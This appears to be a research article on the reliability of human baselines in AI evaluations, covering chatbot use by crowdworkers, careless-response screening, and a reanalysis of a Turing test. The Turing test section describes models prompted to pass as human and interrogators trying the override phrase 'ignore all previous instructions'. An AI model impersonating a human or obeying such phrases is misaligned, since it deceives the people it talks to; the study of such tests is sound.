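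Summarizing invites AI use because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Westwood and Samuel Frederick looked for AI use on one survey platform by checking typing speed and pasting, and reported a rate of 4.4%. Rothschild and colleagues replied that Westwood and Frederick had not first applied the known countermeasures, so a typical researcher would see a lower rate. They also complained that the pair had published neither the questionnaire nor the analysis, so readers cannot tell how much of the 4.4% was an artifact of the method. Pasting is ambiguous evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but some of them may have been moving their own words.

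In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched conversations to submissions by time, then used a language model to judge whether each overlapping conversation had contributed to an answer. Of the 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100, or 1.0%, with no sign of an increase over the period.

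The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these workers used ChatGPT in only about one submission in eighteen. Of the assisted submissions, 40% contained only one exchange with the chatbot.

The 1% figure could be too low because about three-quarters of the 408 also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have. People who cheated heavily may also have been reluctant to share their histories, although those who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The figure could be too high because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker.

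### How the figures fit together

Westwood's 99.8%, the 30% for summaries and the 1% for Prolific submissions do not contradict each other. The 99.8% is one agent's success rate in trials that its builder ran, and it does not measure how often agents enter real studies. The 30% applies to a single task that suits chatbots. The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, most of which gave participants less reason to use a chatbot.

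Sehgal and colleagues also report that 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. These workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so someone who consulted ChatGPT once in three years counts toward the 68% but adds almost nothing to the 1%. The 68% is therefore a badly misleading guide to AI use in any one study's data.

In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. A method that hides individual answers gave 14%. About 63% of the workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if those weekly users had behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all the workers should have said "yes". The groups differ in other ways, but many workers had probably forgotten using AI or preferred not to say so.

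The average of 1% is likely too optimistic for human baselines. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and human baselines for difficult benchmarks are often both. Roughly half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which most benchmarks test. Gordon and colleagues also saw signs of chatbot use mainly on open-ended or difficult questions.

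Multiple-choice questions offer little protection against AI assistance. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's optional detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended text. Payment did not discourage the practice either, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the rate for the others. They paid for all 60 reviewed submissions where the instructions explicitly forbade AI.

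### When the human side is partly AI

When some participants use AI to answer, the human baseline measures a mixture of people and AI. Suppose people score 80% on a test without help and a model scores 95%. If 30% of the "human" answers come from a chatbot that also scores 95%, the human baseline rises to 84.5% and the model's lead shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. If only 1% do, the baseline rises by 0.15 points, too little to notice. On questions that people find easy and chatbots get wrong, assisted answers would instead lower the human score, which would also make the model look closer to human.

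The damage is greater when participants supply the texts that others judge. Suppose researchers pay crowdworkers to write stories, pair each one with a machine's story and ask judges which is the machine's. If a chatbot wrote 30% of the crowdworkers' stories, both texts in those pairs come from a machine and the judges can only guess. Judges who would otherwise be right 70% of the time now score 64%. Random answers from 30% of the judges would cause the same drop, but here every judge may have read every word, so an attention check for the judges would not reveal the problem. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that AI-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled each other, so a sample of them would understate how much human writing varies.

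In preference studies, a judge who asks a chatbot which reply is better reports the chatbot's choice. This could well happen, since more than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers. The effect on the win rate is hard to predict because it depends on whether the chatbot picks the same replies that people do.

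Screening for carelessness can make a human baseline less accurate when some respondents use a chatbot. Suppose that on the same four-option test, 60% of the answers come from attentive people, 10% from random clicking and 30% from a chatbot. The average is 79%, close to the true human score of 80%, because the random answers lower it about as much as the chatbot's answers raise it. If attention checks then remove all the random answers and none of the chatbot's, the baseline rises to 85%.

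## Finding careless respondents: Pew's test of three screening methods

Researchers look for careless respondents by adding attention checks or by searching for signs of carelessness in the answers and response times they already have. Neither method identifies them with certainty, so every screening rule removes some honest participants and keeps some careless ones.

### Questions that test attention

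An instructed-response item tells the participant which option to choose, for example "Please select 'Moderately Inaccurate' for this item". *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, put three such items among every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. A trap question asks about something impossible or nearly so, such as whether the participant can teleport. Trap questions catch people who answer "yes" to everything, but not those who answer "no" to everything. Researchers can also ask for a short written answer and look for gibberish or irrelevant replies.

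### Signs in the answers and timings

The simplest sign is speed. A widely used rule flags anyone who averages less than two seconds per item, because it is hard to read and rate a statement any faster. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* that such thresholds are often educated guesses.

Other tools use the answers themselves. Researchers can measure a person's longest run of identical answers, or check whether the person answers similar statements alike and opposite statements differently. Suppose people rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the last four are the opposites of the first four. Statement 1 might be "I am usually calm" and statement 5 "I am often anxious".

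| Respondent | Statements 1–4 | Their opposites | Longest run | Correlation between opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 5, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Repeats 2-3-4-5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | +1 |
| Always answers 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | Undefined |

The person who repeats 2-3-4-5 never gives the same answer twice in a row, so their longest run looks normal. The correlation identifies them because they agree with each statement exactly as much as with its opposite. The two-second rule would also flag them if they finished in 12 seconds. The correlation can't detect the person who always answers 4, since it requires answers that vary, but their run of eight identical answers is obvious. This is why researchers usually combine several tools.

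Mahalanobis distance compares all of a person's answers with the sample average at once:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the person's answers, m is the list of average answers, and S describes how much the answers to each item vary and how they correlate. Because the formula takes correlations into account, an odd combination of answers, such as claiming to be both very talkative and very quiet, can produce a large distance even if each answer is common. But the method would miss someone who clicks at random near the middle of the scale, because those answers are close to the average.

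Mixture models treat the data as a blend of attentive and careless answers and estimate the probability that each answer is careless, so they don't need a fixed cut-off. Ulitzsch and colleagues adapted theirs from a model for ability tests. In that model, the time for a real attempt depends on the person's speed and on the item, while the time for a rapid guess depends on neither and tends to be shorter. Suppose that 10% of answers are careless, and that a time of 1.5 seconds is ten times as likely for a careless answer as for an attentive one. The probability that a 1.5-second answer is careless is then (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or about 53%. If the time were only three times as likely, the probability would be 25%.

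A model that assesses each answer separately can keep the good answers of someone who gave up halfway, but its results depend on its assumptions. *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026) warns that mixture models must specify what careless answers look like, and that a wrong specification can bias the estimated careless share. A model based on response times makes fewer assumptions about the answers, but it may miss careless people who answer slowly.

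### How accurate the tools are

To measure a screening method's accuracy, researchers need to know which respondents were careless. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, therefore told some participants to answer carelessly, either throughout or only in the last third of the questionnaire. In two experiments, 698 conscripts in Switzerland watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and rated his personality on 60 statements. In two more, 962 Prolific workers rated their own personality twice, carefully the first time.

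The table gives the probability that each tool ranks a randomly chosen careless respondent as more careless than a randomly chosen careful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The consistency measure repeatedly splits each personality scale into random halves and checks whether a person's scores on the two halves agree.

| Tool | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three trap questions | 0.62–0.66 | 0.76–0.83 |
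| Eight trap questions | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Eight instructed-response items | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Consistency within scales | 0.77–0.86 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77–0.88 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Average time per item | Chance to 0.69 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Longest run of identical answers | Chance to 0.59 | Chance to 0.70 |

Speed is useful for finding people who rush through the whole survey, but less so for finding those who become careless late in it. The longest run of identical answers is such a weak sign that Goldammer and colleagues advise against using it. They also recommend at least eight trap questions, although earlier guidance suggested no more than three. With the cut-off set so that 5% of careful people fail, three trap questions detected 47% of the people who were careless throughout, and eight detected 95%.

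Combining all the effective indirect tools (indirect tools need no extra questions) worked better still. At the same cut-off, the combination detected 72% to 100% of the people who were careless throughout and 51% to 100% of those who were careless in the last third. Detection would probably fall short of 100% elsewhere, because Goldammer and colleagues seem to have tuned the combination on the same people they then classified. They also calculated Mahalanobis distance against a norm set by careful respondents, which they could do only because they knew who had been careful.

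Even an accurate tool flags many careful people when few respondents are careless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, and a tool detects 47% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 47 careless people and 45 careful ones.

Screening can work much worse than that. In *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, researchers told some online participants to answer normally and others to finish quickly without reading carefully. Mahalanobis distance had identified practically all the random respondents in a computer simulation, but it found only 18% of the careless people. The best method, a machine-learning model that used answers and response times, detected 60% of the careless people and wrongly flagged 29% of the careful ones. In a sample of 180 people, 18 of them careless, it would flag about 11 careless people and 47 careful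 ones, so 81% of its flags would be wrong.

One likely reason for the difference is that the questionnaire's items correlated only weakly with each other, so even attentive people showed little consistency. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) similarly found, across nine survey datasets, that how well its methods detected inattentive people depended more on whether the survey contained groups of overlapping questions than on how sophisticated the model was.

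### What Pew found

People who pretend to be careless may behave differently from those who really are. The Pew Research Center therefore tested screening on ordinary members of opt-in panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a ten-minute survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The researchers let everyone finish, worked out whom each of three methods would have removed, and compared the quality of the remaining data. They could not calculate detection rates, because nobody knows which respondents were bogus.

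Pew's first method was to ask respondents four trap questions: whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist; had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920; had visited the International Space Station; or had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built. Between 6% and 10% said "yes" to each question, and 18% said "yes" to at least one.

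CloudResearch's prescreening system, Sentry, asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device, browser and location. It would have removed 48% of the sample. Of those who failed, 70% gave a poor written answer and 47% showed yea-saying, while only 7% failed a check for fraudulent behavior.

For the third method, the researchers asked respondents for their name and address and looked for a match in a commercial database of registered voters. Just over half declined to give their details, and another 13% gave details that did not match, so this method removed 64% of respondents.

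| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect over 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

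The written answers were to a question about what politicians should know about the respondent's situation. Problematic answers included "Pizza" and "Open a Checking Account Online for Free". About 1% of all answers looked AI-written, but the researchers could recognise only those with an obvious AI style.

The order effect is the extra support an option gets from appearing first. On one question, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that option came first, compared with 34% when it came second. Trap questions cut this nine-point gap to four points, and prescreening cut it to five, but voter-file matching raised it to 14.

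Of these measures, the order effect is the fairest test. Trap questions were bound to reduce the number of people who say "yes" to everything, since "yes" was the wrong answer to all four. Prescreening tests for both that habit and poor written answers, so it had an advantage on those two measures. Neither method screens for people who favour the first option, yet both cut the average order effect by about half, and trap questions removed far fewer people. Many of the additional people removed by prescreening may have been honest, or careless in ways these measures don't show.

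Voter-file matching made the data worse because honest people were more reluctant to give their address. Among those who declined, only 3% said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Pew lost the more careful half of the sample by removing everyone who declined. Matching the rest to voter records did not help either, since the share of yea-sayers stayed at 12%. Some bogus respondents had given details, possibly someone else's, that matched a real voter. Among adults under 30, the share of yea-sayers rose from 10% to 25% after screening. A study that asks doctors or programmers to prove their identity could make the same mistake if genuine experts are less willing than impostors to hand over documents.

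Better data can give a less accurate result, as happened with the voting question. Without screening, Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the real result of about 50% for Trump and 48% for Harris. All three screening methods moved the estimate further from that result. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents tend to claim they voted for the winner. Those who said "yes" to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points, while similar respondents in an earlier study claimed to have voted for Biden in 2020 by 34 to 51 points. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, and the bogus ones had cancelled out that error. Researchers therefore cannot judge a screening method by whether it moves the result closer to the figure they expected.

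### What exclusion costs

Some honest people fail attention checks. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite a study in which people read the checks aloud and some still gave an unexpected answer. Strict rules exclude more of these people. If conscientious people fail 5% of checks, a rule that requires three correct answers out of three will exclude 14% of them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators of German TikTok comments about immigrants had to pass at least 80% of the checks in a qualification test. One annotator was excluded for failing one check out of three.

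Exclusion can also change the make-up of the sample, even if every excluded person was careless. Ulitzsch and colleagues note that carelessness is related to education and personality. Suppose half the participants in a benchmark study are graduates who would score 90% if they paid attention, and the other half would score 70%. The baseline should be 80%. If 10% of the graduates and 30% of the others are careless, and the researchers remove exactly those people, the remaining participants average about 81%. The error is small here, but it would grow if the two groups differed more in ability or carelessness.

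Choosing the rule after seeing the data is riskier, because the choice can produce the result. Suppose 216 of 400 judges (54%) prefer the AI's text, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.12). The researchers then exclude the 40 fastest judges, 16 of whom chose the AI's text. Of the remaining 360 judges, 200 (55.6%) prefer the AI's text, and the result is significant (p = 0.04). Forty people clicking at random would choose the AI's text 16 times or fewer about one time in seven. Researchers who can also try a different time limit, an attention check or a consistency rule have several more chances of getting a significant result by luck.

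Some exclusion rules remove respondents until the data reach a desired result. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday events last, collected five crowdworkers' answers per task and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If agreement in a batch was below 0.6, the researchers discarded all the answers from the worker with the lowest estimated competence, and repeated this until agreement reached 0.6. The final average was 0.68. This may produce cleaner labels, but the figure is poor evidence that people agree, since the researchers kept removing workers until they did. The rule could easily remove someone with an unusual but reasonable view.

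Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the rule before they look at the results, but readers often cannot tell whether they did. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined human evaluation in 284 papers on AI-written text and found that many left out important details about its design.

### Which tools work when people judge AI output

Consistency measures and Mahalanobis distance are of little use when someone compares ten pairs of texts, because the ten answers need not be related. There is no personality scale to split in half, and there are no opposite statements. The longest run of same-side answers is more useful if the researchers shuffle the sides and include enough pairs. A judge with no side preference would pick the same side in all of ten pairs only about one time in 500, but in all of five pairs one time in 16, which is too often to justify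 excluding anyone.

Researchers can put trap questions in the background questionnaire of almost any study. These questions are good at finding yea-sayers, but Zorowitz and colleagues showed that someone can fail them and still make an effort on the main task.

Researchers can place instructed-response items among the texts, but when there are only two options, someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing at least two out of three. The items also test only whether the judge noticed an instruction. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one annotator passed the checks but barely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively.

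Obvious items are more like the real task. They are comparisons that anyone who reads the texts should get right, such as one between a fluent answer and an answer about the wrong subject. They also serve as a positive control by showing whether participants can detect a difference when there is one. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), crowdworkers evaluated summaries, and 5% to 10% of the questions in each task were hidden checks with known answers.

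Researchers can use obvious items to estimate the careless share c without excluding anyone. If attentive judges always get the item right and careless ones guess, then:

c = (1 − pass rate) ÷ (1 − g)

With two options, a pass rate of 90% means that about 20% of the answers were careless. If 400 judges each answer one such item, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 14% to 26%. The estimate will be too low if some judges read just enough to pass the easy item and then skim the hard ones, and too high if the item is less obvious than the researchers thought.

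Checks that seem obvious can be hard to pass. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. One of the two checks was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. Two AI models passed the check discussed in the paper, so such checks offer little protection against AI agents.

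The 76% of workers who failed were not necessarily all careless. Many marked too many errors, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in a long hotel description assumed it was false. That would be closer to satisficing than to random clicking. In an earlier dataset, where people only had to choose a category of error and faced one check, roughly two-thirds of the judgments remained after the researchers removed everyone who failed. The pass rate evidently depends on the task as well as on the workers.

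Evaluators can also show a judge the same pair of texts twice, far apart in the task and with the sides swapped. A judge with a real preference should usually choose the same text again. One who always picks the left-hand text will switch texts, and one who clicks at random will repeat the choice about half the time.

Reading time is also more informative if researchers compare it with the length of the text. Adults read roughly 250 words a minute, so two 200-word texts take about a minute and a half. Someone who answers in ten seconds cannot have read both, but would pass a fixed limit such as the five-second minimum per task in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*. If the texts vary in length, researchers can check whether a judge spends longer on the long ones. But a fast judge is not always careless, since the first line may give away the answer.

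Goldammer and colleagues did not test repeated pairs or reading speed, so the table below shows what one would expect rather than measured results.

| Judge | Obvious pair | Repeated pair, sides swapped | Time on longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a clear opinion | Right | Same text | Longer |
| Careful, but has no idea | Right | Same text about half the time | Longer |
| Clicks at random | Right half the time | Same text half the time | No longer |
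| Always picks the left-hand text | Right half the time | Different text | No longer |
| Always picks the longer text | Depends on which text is longer | Same text | No longer |

No single check is enough to identify careless judges. Repeated pairs cannot distinguish a careful judge who can't tell which text is AI-written from one who clicks at random, and excluding both would make people look better at spotting AI text than they are. Judges who always pick the longer text answer repeated pairs consistently, so researchers need some obvious pairs in which the shorter text is the right answer to detect them.

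### Whether warnings prevent carelessness

Preventing careless answers would be better than removing them, and many researchers try to do this with a warning. Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, tested one on 812 Mechanical Turk workers who filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire. One group was shown a warning that the survey contained ways of catching careless respondents, who would not be paid. A second group had to type the warning out, and a control group saw no warning.

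The warning had no significant effect on any of the nine measures of carelessness. Half of the people who saw it spent eight seconds or less on the page. In the warned group, 48% failed at least one of six attention checks, compared with 45% in the control group. Warnings may still have a small benefit, because the study was too small to detect one reliably and some earlier studies found that warnings helped.

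Typing out the warning helped slightly on some measures. People in this group answered opposite statements more consistently and described themselves as more diligent. Only 37% failed a check, but the number of failed checks did not differ significantly from the control group's.

More people in the typing group also dropped out, which may explain much of the improvement. The control group ended with 289 people, of whom 159 passed every check and 130 failed at least one. The typing group ended with 229, of whom 144 passed every check and 85 failed at least one. If the groups started out about equal, the typing group lost 60 more people than the control group did. It ended with 45 fewer people who failed a check but only 15 fewer who passed them all, as one would expect if the typing task mainly drove away people who were going to be careless. Brühlmann and colleagues could not tell whether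 this happened or whether the warning made the remaining people more attentive. The difference may not matter much to a researcher who only wants cleaner data, but it matters for a human baseline, because people who leave at the start change the sample just as exclusions do, and they leave no answers that could show how they differed.

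## The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to test whether a machine can imitate a person. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and then decides which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the actual human. The study first circulated as a preprint in 2025 and is probably the best-known evidence that people cannot tell a chatbot from a person in conversation.

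The players were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds online, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, had five minutes, and could stop early. Students earned course credit and Prolific workers earned a fee, but nobody earned more for a correct verdict. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) criticises this lack of incentive and the absence of a quiz to check that players had understood the task. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

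GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, each took the test with two prompts. The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The plain prompt told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. The test also included two weaker systems: GPT-4o with the plain prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules for matching and replacing keywords. The table gives win rates, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human.

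| AI witness | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| Llama with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| Llama without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

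Some readers of the published transcripts objected that the interrogators had hardly tried. In their view, people who only wanted their credits sent a few casual messages and picked someone. In one conversation, a student asks about a favourite TV show and then which psychology class the other player is taking.

### Whether the interrogators were guessing

Random guessing by interrogators cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because guessing only pulls a win rate towards 50%. It could explain a pass with a win rate closer to 50%. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so any program would pass if every interrogator guessed at random. They included ELIZA as a positive control for this reason. Interrogators chose the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they cannot all have been guessing.

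The win rates also put a ceiling on the careless share c. Suppose that a fraction c of the verdicts against every AI witness are coin tosses. Half of those go to the AI and half to the human, so every AI witness must win at least c/2 of its games and lose at least c/2, whatever the attentive interrogators do. Therefore:

c ≤ 2 × (the smallest win rate or loss rate of any AI witness)

On Prolific, the smallest of these rates is GPT-4.5's loss rate with the persona, 24.5% (36 of 147), so c is at most about 49%. Among students, the smallest is GPT-4o's win rate, 16.7%, so c is at most about 33%. Both limits are uncertain because the samples are small. Using the upper ends of the rates' 95% confidence intervals would raise the limits to about 64% and 57%.

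The calculation assumes that guessing was equally common against every opponent. This assumption is reasonable for people who never intended to try, since they did not know which AI they would face. It is less reasonable for people who tried at first but gave up, because they would have guessed more often against the convincing models.

The real share of guesses was probably well below these ceilings. c could be 49% on Prolific only if every attentive interrogator chose GPT-4.5 over the human, and 33% among students only if no attentive student mistook GPT-4o for the human. People also had reasons for some of their mistakes. Several chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, including one who doubted that an AI would be so rude.

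Blaming GPT-4.5's 73% win rate on random clicking implies that attentive people found the model even more convincing than the study reported. If 20% of verdicts were coin tosses, its win rate among the other interrogators was (73 − 10) ÷ 80, or about 79%. If 30% were, it was about 83%. ELIZA's win rate would fall from 23% to 17% or 12%, respectively.

### Low effort that favours the AI

Other kinds of low effort could have helped GPT-4.5. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they cited linguistic style most often, in 27% of games. An interrogator who exchanges a few pleasantries and then picks whoever writes more casually would usually choose a model instructed to use slang.

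The ELIZA control detects interrogators who pick at random. But an interrogator who looks only for slang would still get a perfect score against ELIZA, because it doesn't write like a young person online.

Such people would have to supply about 58% of the verdicts to explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate by themselves, assuming they chose it nine times in ten and everyone else split evenly. That share isn't impossible, because a diligent interrogator in 2025 could also have used the shortcut, believing that chatbots always write formally.

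The human witnesses may have been careless too. A dull player who types "ok" and "not much" can look like a program, so the AI can win even when the interrogator does nothing wrong. If GPT-4.5 won every game against dull players and half of the others, about 46% of the witnesses would need to be dull to produce its 73% win rate. But ELIZA won only 23% of its games, so at most 23% of witnesses were dull, unless dull players could still beat ELIZA. With 23% dull witnesses, GPT-4.5's win rate would be only about 62%.

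Rahimov and colleagues argue instead that a win rate above 50% means something went wrong with the experiment, because a machine can at best be indistinguishable from a person. They were writing about an earlier test by the same group, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 only 46% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply in effect that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which some real people match better than others, so a model can beat most people at seeming human. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This seems right, and it means the 73% win rate reflects what people expected of humans and chatbots in 2025 as much as it reflects GPT-4.5 itself.

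### Weak questions and missed clues

The transcripts do support a milder form of the objection, that interrogators tried but asked easy questions. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, said something bizarre, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did any of these. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because models' training data contains so many descriptions of both.

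Jones and Bergen note that the people who thought of typing nonsense may have been better interrogators anyway, so the tactic might not have worked for everyone.

Making small talk also doesn't mean that an interrogator wasn't trying. The median game lasted 4.2 of the five minutes allowed, although interrogators could give their verdict at any time and someone who wanted only the fee could have done so within seconds. The short games don't look like guesses either. Against ELIZA, interrogators were significantly more accurate in shorter games, presumably because they recognised a machine and stopped.

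A reanalysis helps to distinguish interrogators' poor questions from their poor reading of the answers. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and had AI systems judge which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The AI judges couldn't ask questions, so they had to rely on what the interrogators' questions had brought out.

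| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when it had the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

When the AI had no persona, the conversations contained plenty of evidence of which party was the AI, and the human judges missed much of it. Random guessing could not account for all of their errors. If attentive people could read a transcript as well as Claude Opus 4.6, about 60% of the human verdicts would have to be random guesses to lower accuracy from 96% to 69%, and that share is above the estimated ceiling for either group. Attentive people may not read that well, though, because the AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training.

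In the persona games, by contrast, even a model that processed every line did only slightly better than chance, so a person who read just as carefully would probably have had little to go on. The interrogators were limited more by the questions they had asked, or by the shortness of the games, than by how attentively they read the replies. The replies did contain some evidence of another kind. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is, was right for 89% of all pairs and did about as well with the persona as without it, but people cannot calculate word probabilities while they chat.

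### When the choice of participants changed the verdict

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in both groups. Without it, the result depended on which group did the judging. GPT-4.5 scored 42% on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50%, so it passed by Jones and Bergen's standard, but it clearly failed among students, with 28%. Llama showed the same pattern, with 47% on Prolific and 26% among students. A team that had recruited only on Prolific could have reported that neither model needs a persona to pass.

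That conclusion would have been fragile. GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 53%. If 30% of the interrogators' verdicts were random guesses, the remaining interrogators chose the AI in about 21 of 53 games, which is borderline significantly below chance. Careless answers could therefore have decided this outcome, although they could not have produced the 73% win rate.

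To test whether extra guessing explains the gap between the groups, we can calculate what share of the students' verdicts would have to be replaced with coin tosses to match the Prolific figures. The share is 29% for ELIZA and 26% for GPT-4o. These are close, though the difference between the groups is not significant for either system by itself. The share would have to be 65% for GPT-4.5 without the persona and 88% for Llama without it, both above the ceiling of 49%.

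More guessing on Prolific can't explain the results with the persona. It would have moved GPT-4.5's win rate down from 69% among students towards 50%, but the rate on Prolific was 76%. It could have raised Llama's rate from 45% to 50% at most, but the rate on Prolific was 65%. Some Prolific workers may well have guessed more than the students did, but as a group they also did tend to find the persona convincing.

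Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had an advantage because they shared a campus, so they could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang and recognise a wrong answer. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, offers the same explanation. It is plausible but seems incomplete. The prompt for the student games gave the models the current psychology class schedule, so the models had some local knowledge too. Students were also more accurate than Prolific workers with every strategy but one, and the gap was widest for questions about logic, mathematics and current events, where knowing the campus should hardly matter.

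Age may partly explain why the persona worked better on Prolific. The students averaged 21 years old and the Prolific workers 39, and the persona imitates a young person who uses slang. A student witness probably writes similarly, so slang doesn't help the interrogator choose. A 39-year-old witness may write differently, and an interrogator who associates slang with humans would then pick the AI. This is speculation, however, and the interrogators' age did not consistently predict their accuracy.

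Prolific workers may also have made less effort as they played more games. Their accuracy varied significantly with the number of games they had completed, and Rahimov and colleagues point out that it fell. They think that players may have learned to spot one AI and then looked for the same signs in a different one, but tiredness would have the same effect. The students' accuracy did not change significantly. Their estimates of how well they had done also correlated with their real accuracy, while the Prolific workers' estimates did not. One would expect this if more of the Prolific workers were guessing, although four verdicts per person are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well.

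### More time and more reason to try

The published version adds a test with 15-minute games, in which 205 other Prolific workers played 396 games and could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the test used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, so both passed. ELIZA won 17%, which means c is at most about 34%, a lower limit than in the first Prolific study.

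Llama's win rate moved towards 50%, from 65% in the five-minute Prolific games, and ELIZA's fell. A likelier explanation than more guessing in a long, tiring game is that people judged somewhat more accurately when they had more time. More guessing would also have moved Llama's win rate towards 50%, but it would have raised ELIZA's. Both changes could be due to chance, and GPT-5's lower figure may reflect the change of model. The replication does show that the five-minute limit wasn't the only reason the models passed. It offered no reward for accuracy either, so we can't tell from it how motivated people would do.

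By contrast, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in a laboratory test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*). The team set no time limit, let each person play only once, and had an experimenter monitor the rooms by video. The interrogators were not experts, since the team excluded people from computer science and philosophy. By the same calculation as before, c was at most about 5%, or 28% at the upper end of the confidence interval.

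Supervision and unlimited time may have helped the interrogators, but so did a weaker opponent. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was prompted to use formal language in answers of up to two sentences. Even in the five-minute games, interrogators had correctly identified GPT-4o as the machine 79% of the time when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other models may have passed because of short time limits, but in their own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was correct.

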